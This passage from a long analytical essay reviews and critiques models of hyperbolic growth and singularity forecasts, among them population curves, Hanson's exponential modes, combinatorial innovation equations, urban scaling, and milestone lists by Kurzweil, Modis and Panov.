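
He took τ to be the length of a generation, about 45 years. Centuries before t_c, the added term has little effect, so the population follows the hyperbola. At t_c the yearly gain peaks at C/τ² instead of becoming infinite, and the population later levels off at πC/τ. With the value of C from 1960, the peak gain is about 90 million people a year and the ceiling is about 12.5 billion.

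Kapitza extended his curve for world population back 1.6 million years. The curve allows for the slowdown in growth, but Golosovsky objects that its formula is hard to justify and doesn't make clear why growth slowed. Kapitza put t_c at 2007 and later moved it to 2000, by which time the yearly increase in population had already peaked.

Yakovenko argues that neither date can be right, because a straight line through past values of 1/N reaches zero in 2030. Kapitza's τ weakens this objection because it bends the 1/N plot slightly. A straight line through his formula's own values for 1800 and 1950 reaches zero in about 2021, even with t_c set to 2007.

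### Korotayev's surplus and literacy

In 2006 Andrey Korotayev, Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina published equations that included output as well as population. They built on Kremer's theory but replaced technology with the surplus S, the amount each person produces beyond subsistence. In Golosovsky's notation, with m for subsistence and r and γ as constants, the simplest version is:

dN/dt = r·N·S/m

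dS/dt = γ·N·S

A larger surplus per person, S, makes the population, N, grow faster, and a larger population makes S grow faster. Dividing one equation by the other shows that S rises in proportion to N, so the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. B is therefore 1, and both N and S diverge in finite time. The total surplus, N times S, grows as the square of the population.

To allow for the fall in births, the three authors multiplied population growth by 1 − l, where l is the share of people who can read. In their model, literacy spreads as the surplus grows, and once everyone can read, the population stops growing and the surplus grows exponentially indefinitely. Golosovsky points out that output has not grown this way. The surplus was growing about 4% a year in the 1960s, when the world had three billion people, and its growth rate then fell along with the population's.

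Golosovsky's own change to the equations matters more for the question of divergence. He replaced S/m in the first equation with S/(S + m), which can never exceed 1, so the population's growth rate cannot rise above r. In the long run the population grows exponentially and the surplus double-exponentially, and both stay finite at every date. The change adds no constants, and he says the model now holds until about 1960 instead of about 1870. The population's growth rate departs from the model earlier, after the population passed two billion in 1927. So a law without a singularity described the years of fastest acceleration at least as well as the law with one.

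### Johansen and Sornette's 2052

Johansen and Sornette looked for the same curve in eight series: United Nations figures for population from year 0 to 1998, the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the same period, and six stock indices. The Dow Jones series started in 1790, more than a century before the index existed, because a private foundation had extrapolated it backwards. The S&P series started in 1871, and the four regional and world indices in 1920 or later.

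They fitted a power law in the time remaining:

p = a + b·(t_c − t)^z

If z is negative, p diverges at t_c. In terms of the growth equation, z equals −1/B. Many sets of constants fitted almost equally well, so they first fixed t_c at a few dates between 2030 and 2060 and checked that the data then gave roughly straight lines on logarithmic axes. Moving t_c from 2030 to 2050 improved the population fit for recent data and worsened it for the early centuries.

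For output and share prices they fitted the logarithm of the series, which changes the claim. If the logarithm of output is b/(t_c − t), the growth rate of output is the square of that logarithm divided by b. The growth rate then rises more slowly than any positive power of output, but still just fast enough for output to diverge in finite time.

Fitting t_c to the data gave 2078 for the plain population curve, with B at about 0.53. That curve implies population growth of 2.4% a year in 1998, but actual growth was about 1.4%.

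Johansen and Sornette thought some of the scatter around the curve was real, so they added waves to the formula. The waves are "log-periodic", meaning they repeat at equal steps in the logarithm of the time remaining. Each wave here lasts a little over a third as long as the one before. Similar waves appear in physical models of cracking materials, and Johansen and Sornette had reported them in share prices before market crashes. Adding the waves cut the typical error for population to about a quarter of its earlier size and moved the date to 2056, though a second solution gave 2079.

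The smaller error is not surprising, because the formula now had seven adjustable numbers instead of four and was fitted to at most 19 population figures. Those figures are also not independent observations. The paper acknowledges that all the statistics for past centuries come from some kind of regression model, which may add regularities of its own.

Their published date, 2052 ± 10, comes from fitting eight versions of the population data, with a few points added or removed at either end. Seven versions gave dates from 2043 to 2062, and the ten-year margin is the spread among these fits to nearly the same data. The eighth version, which ended in 1970, gave 2034, and they treated it as an exception.

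The order of the dates is more informative than their spread, because the predicted singularity moved 28 years later as the data were extended from 1970 to October 1999. It was 64 years away with data ending in 1970, 63 years away with data ending in 1980, 53 in 1990, 58 in 1998, and 62 in October 1999. The predicted date did not change between the 1980 and 1990 fits. If the population had been following one hyperbola, the date would have stayed fixed throughout and the time left would have shrunk by 30 years.

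The fits to the Dow Jones are no more certain. The three best solutions put t_c at 2053, 2046 and 2067, and their errors differ by less than 0.3%. Johansen and Sornette had already discarded most of the solutions because the constants in them fell outside the range seen before earlier crashes. In the best solution, the index's growth rate becomes infinite, but the index itself reaches about 80 billion points. They used this curve to forecast that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised readers to be very skeptical of the later stages. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and began 2026 below 50,000.

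They expected a change of regime around t_c rather than a literal infinity, and suggested several possible outcomes, including a severe recession, a world of rich fortresses surrounded by the poor, and a society that values knowledge more than material goods. If people settled other planets, growth might accelerate towards another singularity centuries later. Because these outcomes are so varied, only the predicted date could be shown to be wrong.

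They also offered a theory of why population and markets might diverge on the same date. Even with a constant population, better technology raises output, savings turn some of the output into equipment, and better-equipped researchers improve technology faster. Suppose 1% more technology raises the output of research by φ%, and 1% more equipment raises it by ψ%. Technology and equipment then diverge together if φ + ψ is above 1, even if each is below 1. This extends the theory, because growth could diverge after the population had stopped growing, but they gave no measurement of φ or ψ.

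### One hyperbola or several

Ron Nielsen, of Griffith University in Australia, fitted straight lines to the reciprocals of population and output. In *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015), he found three hyperbolas for population, covering 10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE, and 1400 to 1950 CE. He described the growth since 1950 as a transition to an unknown trend.

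Nielsen's constants imply that the first hyperbola would have reached infinity in about 103 BCE. The growth rate rose from 0.01% a year to 0.25% by 500 BCE, then fell to 0.07% by 500 CE. If these figures are right, the population has already left one hyperbola centuries before its critical date and then grown more slowly. However, Nielsen considers the data from before the Common Era less accurate and less consistent.

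The second hyperbola diverges in 2013 and the third in 2037. Nielsen confirmed the 2037 date in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) and noted that the population had begun to depart from the curve 87 years before then.

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, used the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates to fit one hyperbola to world output from 1000 to 1955, with a critical date of 1972. Output stopped following that curve in about 1955 and has since grown roughly exponentially. He also fitted a hyperbola to each region, with critical dates from 1897 for the countries of the former Soviet Union to 2473 for African data from before 1820.

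The regional and world fits cannot all be laws of growth, because a sum of hyperbolas with different critical dates is not a hyperbola. The sum diverges at the earliest of those dates, so if every region had stayed on its own curve, world output would have become infinite in 1897, 75 years before the date given by the world curve.

Nielsen concluded that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of world population or output, because he could see no bend in the lines at that time. Yakovenko, who also plotted the reciprocal of population, found a sharp bend around 1693. He used a different compilation of estimates, running from 10,000 BCE to 2023, and an equation in which the growth rate has a constant part as well as a part proportional to population:

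growth rate = 1/T + N/C

While the population is small, the constant part dominates and growth is nearly exponential. This fits the data until about 3000 BCE, with the population roughly tripling every 3,000 years. As the population rises, the second part dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic. With constants fitted to the data before 1700, the equation diverges in 3130. Around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and a fit to the years from 1700 to 2000 diverges in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels.

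Nielsen and Yakovenko therefore disagree about the growth they are trying to explain. For 1650, both put the population at a little under 0.6 billion, but Nielsen's line gives growth of 0.26% a year and Yakovenko's earlier curve gives 0.09%. Whether there is a bend depends on which historical estimates and which equation one trusts. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) comes closer to Yakovenko, finding that the doomsday curve is the best description of the first 290 years of the industrial era but not of the last six decades.

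Yakovenko also replaced the singularity with a peak. In his formula, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, an average decline of about 1.1% a year. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. The world already had about 8.3 billion people in November 2026, more than his maximum. His fit used slightly lower World Bank figures, but at current growth rates even these would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

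He argues that growth had to slow once its timescale became as short as a human life. In his formula, the growth rate therefore peaks around 1998, at about 1.6% a year. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in the 1960s and had been falling for three decades by 1998. His curve still passes close to the population figures from 1700 to 2023, so a formula can closely match the size of a population while getting its growth rate wrong.

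### Hanson's exponential modes

Robin Hanson proposed that output had grown exponentially almost all the time, with a few jumps to a faster rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted this model to two million years of world output. The figures below come from the May 2000 version, which used 54 data points.

Most of the data points came from DeLong. For the period before modern statistics, DeLong had calculated output from population estimates by assuming a relation between income and population growth. This weakens Johansen and Sornette's argument that population and output independently point to the same date.

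Hanson tried two models. The first is a sum of four exponentials. The second combines three exponentials, with an extra constant for each transition that sets how abruptly the faster mode takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest from | Doubling time, three-term blend | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
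| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.8% for the sum, 1.7% for the blend, and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers. The sum has a starting size and a growth rate for each of four terms, and the blend has the same for three terms plus two constants for the transitions. A hyperbola has two adjustable numbers, or three if its exponent can vary.

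Extra adjustable constants always allow a closer fit, but five or six would not normally cut the error by more than four-fifths over 54 points. If the errors were independent, Hanson's models would still win by a wide margin after the usual statistical penalties for extra constants. But output stays above or below the curves for centuries at a time, so the errors are not independent and the data contain far fewer than 54 independent observations. Nielsen's version is no simpler either, since his three hyperbolas for population need six constants, plus the dates at which each starts and stops.

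Hanson also tested his models on data ending in 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The blend, which he preferred, predicted only a 22-fold increase.

Hanson's forecast of another jump is much weaker, because it rests on two or three past transitions and changes with the way he combines them. In the blend, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last, and applying the past speed-ups to industry gives a new mode in which the world economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-term sum gives a doubling time from about 18 days to four years. To estimate when the new mode would start, he assumed that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. This gave dates from 1963 to 2162, some already past when he wrote. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) had forecast a doubling time of between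 one month and four years, starting within about 50 years.

The blend also implied that output would soon grow 11.6% a year, doubling every 6.3 years. World output has grown by roughly 3 to 3.5% a year since 2000, doubling every 20 years or more.

An endless sequence of ever faster modes could diverge in finite time, like Hart's chain of surges. A mode that lasted nine doublings of 2.3 weeks each would end after 21 weeks. If each later mode were a hundred times faster than the one before, the next would last a day and a half, and all the rest together would take less than half an hour. Hanson called it unreasonable to expect such a series, and thought that growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

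### Where the data stop

The table collects the critical dates from these fits. The dates for Nielsen's population curves follow from his constants.

| Fit | Series and years used | Critical date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette, plain curve | Population, 0 to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Population, 0 to 1970 | 2034 |
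| Johansen and Sornette, with waves | Population, 0 to 1999 | 2062 |
| Nielsen | Population, 500 to 1200 | 2013 |
| Nielsen | Population, 1400 to 1950 | 2037 |
| Nielsen | Output, 1000 to 1955 | 1972 |
| Hanson | Output, 2,000,000 BCE to 2000 | 2004 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

Some of this variation comes from the choice of series. Output has an earlier critical date than population in these fits because income per person rose along with population. The formula also matters, since adding waves to it moved the date by 22 years for the same population figures.

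The choice of final year causes the most trouble for forecasting from these curves. Like Kremer, Nielsen stopped before growth slowed, in 1950 for population and 1955 for output, and so left out the strongest evidence against a divergence. Johansen and Sornette included those later years, and the divergence date they estimated from data to 1999 was 28 years later than the one from data to 1970.

Yakovenko's first date shows that extrapolation can also miss an acceleration. Someone fitting his equation in 1700 would have put the divergence more than fourteen centuries away and forecast about 0.8 billion people for today, a tenth of the real number. They could not have predicted coal's effect from the population figures up to 1700.

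## Models in which inventions combine, since 1998

Most of the curves fitted to population and output assume that more people bring faster progress. Another explanation for acceleration does not require population growth. People make new things by combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things. Ten things form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. If a combination can include two or more things, ten things allow 1,013 combinations and twenty allow more than a million.

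### The theory of the adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Once there were gliders and internal combustion engines, for example, the aeroplane was one step away. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, a paper Kauffman co-wrote, used this "theory of the adjacent possible", or TAP, to model the number of different goods in an economy. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

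M(t+1) = (1 − μ)·M(t) + Σ α_i·C(M(t), i)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to i = M(t), and

- M(t) is the number of different things at step t
- μ (mu) is the share of things that go out of use at each step
- C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M
- α_i is the chance that a given combination of i things yields something new in one step, which usually gets smaller as i rises

If only pairs can combine, the number of combinations is about M²/2, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to M. This is the growth equation with B = 1. If up to four things can combine, B is 3 once M is large. If there is no limit on i, the number of things in a combination, the growth rate rises faster than any power of M.

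When every α_i has the same value α, the sum is α·(2^M − M − 1). If every combination works (α = 1) and nothing goes out of use, 2 things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. If α is 0.01, growth starts very slowly. The fractions in the table can be read as averages.

| Step | Number of things |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 25 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 70 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 8 |
| 82 | about 26 |
| 83 | several hundred thousand |
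| 84 | a number more than 100,000 digits long |

The number rises by less than one in the first fifty steps, and almost all the growth comes in the last three. Things going out of use rarely change this pattern. In this example, everything eventually disappears if μ is above 0.005, but below that the number still explodes. Cortês and colleagues found that even a μ of 0.004999 delays the explosion only to about step 690.

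They also describe a variant in which people can improve a single thing without combining it with another. With their constants, the number of things grows by a steady 1% a step until about step 210, when there are about 17 things, and then explodes. The earlier growth shows no sign of this, so they conclude that the timing of such an explosion is essentially impossible to predict. This also makes the theory very hard to test, because centuries of steady exponential growth would be consistent with it.

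### Why the version with steps stays finite

In the continuous version of the model, each new thing can be used as soon as it appears. A new thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since people can make every old combination with or without it. Each addition therefore takes at most half as long as the one before. With the constants in the table, the third thing takes 51.4 steps, the fourth 15.4 and the fifth 6.0, and the infinitely many after that take 5.1 steps altogether. The continuous version diverges after about 78 steps, when the discrete version has only about six things.

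The discrete version can never become infinite, because each step adds only a finite number of things and nobody can use a new thing until the next step. The continuous version can diverge only if there is no minimum time that an invention must take. If a step is a year, the thirty-first thing in the continuous version arrives about two seconds after the thirtieth.

The number of inventions can become infinite in finite time even in a model that counts only whole things. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) modelled things that appear one at a time at random moments. In their example, which starts with ten things, the average wait for the next is 9.6 units of time. It falls to 0.6 when there are a hundred things and to about 0.00005 when there are a thousand. The waits add up to a finite total, averaging about 242 units,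 by which point the number of things is infinite. Preventing this would require a minimum time per invention.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) argue in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that because real systems are discrete, the date of a singularity gives almost no information about when growth will slow. They are right that a model with discrete steps can be run past that date, but it soon gives impossible numbers, as the table's last row shows.

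### Weitzman and the cost of trying

Twenty years before the TAP equation, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a reason why combinations would not make growth explode. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. He argued that the ultimate limits to growth lie less in generating new ideas than in processing them into usable form. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, his example was Thomas Edison, who had to try thousands of materials in his search for a light-bulb filament.

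Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model in continuous time. Let H be the number of new combinations that become possible each year, R the yearly spending on research, and π(x) the chance that a combination succeeds when researchers spend x on it. Spending per combination is R/H, so

new ideas per year = H·π(R/H)

When H is very large, there is little to spend on each combination, and the chance of success is roughly proportional to the spending, so π(x) ≈ p·x, where p is a constant. The formula then becomes H·p·R/H = p·R, so the number of combinations cancels out and only the research budget matters.

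Suppose each idea adds enough to output to fund ten trials a year, each trial combines two ideas, and one trial in 500 produces a new idea. With 1,000 ideas there are about 500,000 pairs but only enough output to fund 10,000 trials, which give 20 new ideas, or growth of 2% a year. With 10,000 ideas there are about 50 million pairs, and 100,000 trials give 200 new ideas, again 2%. The share of pairs that people can try each year has fallen from 2% to 0.2%, and growth is exponential.

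The two models therefore differ on whether trying a combination costs anything. In the TAP equation, a combination's chance of success does not depend on how many others there are. Between steps 82 and 83 of the table, roughly 60 million combinations each have a 1% chance of success, and trying them costs nothing. In Weitzman's model, someone has to pay for every trial. His assumption is more realistic, since even an amateur inventor can try only so many things in a year. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version of TAP in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test, but they leave it for future work.

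Weitzman assumed that a fixed share of output goes to research. Tsur and Zemel let society choose the best share and still got exponential growth in the long run, provided the economy starts with enough capital and research pays well enough. Otherwise it stagnates. They also held the number of workers constant. If extra output led to extra people, as in Kremer's model, the research budget would grow more than in proportion to the stock of ideas, and growth could diverge again, because Weitzman's argument rules out only the divergence that comes from combinations.

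Combinations may fail to produce an explosion even if trying them takes no resources. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) treats each combination of ingredients as a recipe whose quality is drawn at random from a probability distribution. People use only the best recipe they have found. If very good recipes are rare enough, as with an exponential distribution, the best quality rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of recipes. M ingredients allow about 2^M recipes, so the best quality rises roughly in proportion to M. Going from 1,000 ingredients to 2,000 multiplies the number of recipes by 2^1000 but only about doubles the quality of the best one. Steady exponential growth in the number of ingredients then gives steady exponential growth in quality. The number of possible inventions can therefore explode without people becoming much better off, though this depends on how rare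 exceptional recipes are.

### Tools, output and patents

Supporters of TAP have made broad claims for it. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) describes it as a rough fit to the complexity of molecules over 13.8 billion years, of living species over 4 billion, and of human tools since the first stone tools. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman estimate that there were perhaps a dozen kinds of tool 2.6 million years ago, several hundred among the people of Ice Age Europe, thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago, and billions today. These figures may not measure the same thing, because a total in the billions must count minor product variants separately, whereas archaeologists group stone tools into types. Any curve that rises slowly and then steeply would also fit four such rough numbers.

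Koppl and colleagues chose their model's constants to match world output from the year 1 to 2015. They allowed combinations of at most four goods and assumed that, for a given amount of capital and labour, output rises in proportion to the number of goods. Output in the model stays low for centuries and then takes off, although the process of invention never changes. They concluded that the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, such as English institutions or religion. But the model has nine constants, and its population figures come from historical estimates. Population rose more than fortyfold over this period, so the population data account for a large part of the growth in output.

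Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto tested the theory on several series. For world population they allowed only pairs to combine, arguing that reproduction takes two people. This gives a hyperbola with B = 1, and a fit to data from 1000 to 2020 diverges in about 2084. The justification is poor, because doubling a population doubles the number of couples but quadruples the number of possible pairs. The fitted curve also implies that the population was growing by about 120 million people a year around 2020, while the actual figure they cite is about 75 million.

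For world output, they combined a growth equation with the observation that output has risen roughly as the square of population. This gives B = 0.5 and a divergence in about 2048. They report that the equation agrees with recent growth, but they left out a factor of two when they solved it. By the rule for the time left, a divergence in 2048 would require growth of about 7% a year in 2018, but actual growth was about 3%.

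Their most useful test uses American patents. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it involves, so a patent can be treated as a combination of codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly until about 1980, while the number of patents has grown roughly exponentially since about 1860. The number of patents therefore rises exponentially with the number of codes, as the theory predicts if people can combine any number of codes.

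Neither series diverges, because patents rarely add to the stock of codes. In the TAP equation, every new thing becomes an ingredient for the next. In the fitted patent curve, one new code appeared for roughly every 800 patents in 2020, and the number of patents per new code doubles with every 17,000 or so further codes. Patent offices create codes to sort their files, so this is only a rough measure of how often people find a new basic technology. Still, the patent record supports the idea that inventions are combinations, but not the feedback that would make their number diverge.

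Earlier modellers had kept that feedback but weakened it. Bellina and colleagues cite work by Ricard Solé and colleagues (2016), who added ageing to a combinatorial model. Ageing slows innovation and in some cases removes the singularity.

### Cities and ever faster innovation

People also combine ideas by meeting one another, and large cities offer more meetings. In "Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities" (2007), the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and three colleagues compared cities in the United States, Germany and China. They found that many quantities follow

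Y = Y₀·N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is the quantity in question, and Y₀ is a constant that can change over time. Wages, output and patents have an exponent β above 1. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* lists the other two groups: street length and the number of petrol stations have exponents below 1, and household water use and total employment are close to 1. For new patents in American cities β was about 1.27, so a city twice as large had 2.4 times as many.

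To get from this comparison to a forecast, the 2007 paper assumed that cities spend their income on maintaining themselves and growing. Let R be the yearly upkeep per person and E the cost of adding a person. Then

E·dN/dt = Y₀·N^β − R·N

If β is above 1 and income exceeds upkeep, the growth rate eventually rises as N^(β−1), so B is β − 1 and the population diverges in finite time. With β at 1.15 and growth of 2% a year, it diverges within 333 years.

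Bettencourt, West and their colleagues argued that before its population diverges, a city must either stop growing and perhaps collapse, or make a major innovation that resets the growth equation. But the city is larger after each reset, so it reaches the next crisis sooner. The time available shrinks as N^(1−β), where N is the population, so with β at 1.15 a city ten times larger has 29% less time. If the population grew tenfold in every cycle, infinitely many cycles would together take only about 3.4 times as long as the first. Innovation would therefore postpone the divergence but not prevent it, unless growth slowed for another reason.

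As evidence they pointed to New York, where population growth had accelerated in successively shorter bursts. This is one city, and the result depends on where each burst begins and ends. New York has also grown very little by the standard of the equation, from 7.9 million people in 1950 to 8.8 million in 2020.

The exponents also come from comparing different cities at one time, whereas the forecast depends on how a single city changes as it grows, which can be different. According to *Scaling trajectories of cities*, average wages in Sweden were about 3.9% higher in a city twice as large, but rose 9.4% when a given city doubled in size. The larger figure might favour a divergence, although the relation was not robust in labour markets with fewer than 75,000 people. In *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010) themselves separate the general effect of size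 from developments particular to each city.

The equation's weakest assumption is that cities convert income into population growth. A rich city can attract people from elsewhere, but all cities together cannot grow that way for long, and richer parents tend to have fewer children. There is better evidence for a faster pace of life. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* cites evidence that people walk faster in larger cities. It also applies the 2007 argument to whole civilisations, arguing that those that cannot innovate quickly enough burn out unless they give up growth for stability. But faster walking in larger cities does not show that major innovations are arriving at ever shorter intervals. Testing that claim requires dates for the innovations or direct measurements of how fast technologies improve.

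## Milestone lists and measured technical progress, since 1999

Around 2000, writers on acceleration began to collect evidence about technology itself instead of population and output. Some dated its major events, which should get closer together if progress is speeding up. Others measured how much a machine could do for a given size or price.

### Kurzweil's paradigm shifts

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claimed that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes in method, doubles about every ten years. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, compared with about 25 for the twentieth. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) explains, he thought the overall path depends on the succession of technologies, each building on earlier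 ones. Hornell Hart had joined his S-curves in much the same way.

The rate of progress cannot have doubled every ten years for long. A thousand years contain a hundred such doublings, so progress in the year 1000 would have been about 10^30 times slower than in 2000. At that rate, not one paradigm shift would have been completed since the Big Bang. Kurzweil avoided this problem by adding that the acceleration is itself accelerating, but he did not predict a divergence. By "singularity" he meant growth so steep that it looks infinite to people living through it, and he wrote that the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

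In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil illustrated the acceleration with lists of milestones, plotting the date of each against the time until the next. One list came from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) by Theodore Modis, a physicist and futurologist in Geneva, who had drawn on thirteen sets of milestones from scientific sources. His list runs from the first stars, ten billion years ago, to the Internet. Alexander Panov compiled a similar list in Moscow and published it in 2005.

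### Two lists and one hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same formula to both lists. For each milestone, he divided 1 by the number of years until the next, which gives a rate in milestones per year. He then chose the critical date that gave the best fit between this rate and a power of the time remaining. For Modis's list the result was

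milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per century when 200 years remain, and one per thousand years when 2,000 remain. The table compares the fits. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| List and method | Milestones | Fit | Critical date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's list, fitted by Korotayev | 27 | power of 1.003, R² = 0.9989 | 2029 |
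| Panov's list, fitted by Korotayev | 20 | power of 1.01, R² = 0.9991 | 2027 |
| Panov's own calculation | 20 | each phase 2.67 times shorter than the last | 2004 |

Kurzweil had called the trend exponential, but Korotayev pointed out that it is hyperbolic. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had not noticed, because Kurzweil's book prints a curve with a mathematical singularity and explains what such a singularity is a few pages later.

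The divergence is very mild, however. Under the formula, the time left until the critical date in 2029 roughly halves with each milestone, so infinitely many occur before then. But only 31 would occur between 1995 and one second before the critical date.

### Why remembered events fall on a straight line

The main objection to these fits, as to Meyer's four dates, is that people remember recent events better than old ones. If a writer in the year 2000 lists turning points from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, the gaps between them are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years. Each gap is half the age of the event that begins it, so a plot of gap against age on logarithmic axes is a straight line, and the gaps shrink to zero in the year 2000.

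Someone in the year 1000 with the same habit of memory would list events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years earlier. Their plot would be just as straight, but its critical date would be the year 1000. The date depends on when the writer lived, not on the pace of history.

Modis's milestones follow this pattern closely. The table gives some of them, with ages counted back from 2000.

| Milestone | Age in years | Years until the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
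|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First many-celled life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First flowering plants | 139 million | 84 million | 61% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Modern humans | 105,700 | 69,900 | 66% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Printing, the Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 58% |
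| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Electricity, radio, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Across the whole list, the gap is never less than 34% or more than 90% of the age.

The very high R² is less impressive than it looks. A gap can't be longer than the age of the event that begins it, and the ages run from ten billion years down to fifty, so the old events are bound to have the long gaps. If each milestone's age were a random fraction of the previous milestone's age, with every fraction equally likely, R² would still be about 0.98. The real lists have a higher R², but their compilers could choose which events to include and which to group together. One of Modis's entries combines the first primates with an asteroid impact and the extinction of the dinosaurs and dates them all to 54.6 million years ago, whereas Panov dates the end of the dinosaurs to 66 million years ago.

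Nearly all the milestones are also too old to help determine the critical date. Moving that date by a century changes the time between it and the start of agriculture by less than 1%. The estimate therefore depends on the last few gaps between milestones, which give different dates. With Korotayev's constant, the gap from 1775 to 1900 gives a critical date of 2032, the one from 1900 to 1950 gives 2003, and the one from 1950 to 1995 gives 2042.

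The acceleration is real, in that more changed between 1800 and 2000 than between 1000 and 1200. But a list of remembered events would look much like these whether or not history followed a hyperbola, so the lists are very weak evidence that it did.

### Do independent lists agree?

Defenders reply that people working separately have reached the same result. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cited independent calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers that pointed to a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev, who is sympathetic to the idea, pointed out that the Australian, Donald Snooks, had not calculated a date, that Kurzweil had made no formal extrapolation, and that Panov's own answer was 2004.

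Korotayev himself gives a better argument that the two lists are independent. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and had no sources in common. Most of Panov's sources were Russian, while all of Modis's were Western. Only one event, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev had serious doubts about both lists until he found that almost the same equation fitted them.

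This rules out both men having copied the same mistaken source, but they may still have shared a tendency to recall recent events more readily than older ones. Both compiled their lists within a few years of 2000. That tendency alone would give each list a power close to 1 and a critical date near the time of writing, which is what Korotayev found. Lists compiled in different centuries would be a much better test.

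Korotayev was also struck that his dates almost match the doomsday equation's date of 2026.87. He suggests that the feedback between population and invention makes the rate of milestones proportional to population. This might explain the milestones in human history, but eleven of Modis's 27 milestones came before the first humans, and the same curve runs through those too.

He does not expect a divergence either. He thinks acceleration gives way to slower change around the critical date, and that the slowdown has already begun. In the HSE University interview *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, he put the singularity in 2018 and predicted a new wave of acceleration from 2030, with another singularity around 2106, give or take 20 or 30 years.

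### Milestones that did not arrive

Modis never accepted the singularity. His method, as *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes it, treats all milestones as equally important and calculates the complexity each one adds by dividing that importance by the time until the next. If the gaps between milestones keep halving, each milestone adds twice as much complexity as the last. Total complexity plotted against milestone number could then be the start of an endless exponential, with infinitely many milestones in a finite time, or the first half of an S-curve. Modis chose the S-curve in 2002, citing the quality of the fit and common sense. He concluded that complexity was already growing as fast as it ever would.

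About twenty years later, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compared the two readings' different predictions with events. The exponential had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he could find none. The gaps between those dates roughly halve, so on that trend infinitely many milestones would have occurred by around 2021. Korotayev's hyperbola does little better. Counting from 1995, it requires further milestones in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the invention of agriculture.

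Modis used the S-curve to forecast the next milestone around 2033, and thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived, comparable in importance to the Internet, and expected the next around 2050 to 2052. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) again finds a bell-shaped curve that peaks about now. The failure of the exponential forecast is evidence against a near divergence. The S-curve is harder to test, because the forecaster also decides which events count as milestones.

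### Innovation per head

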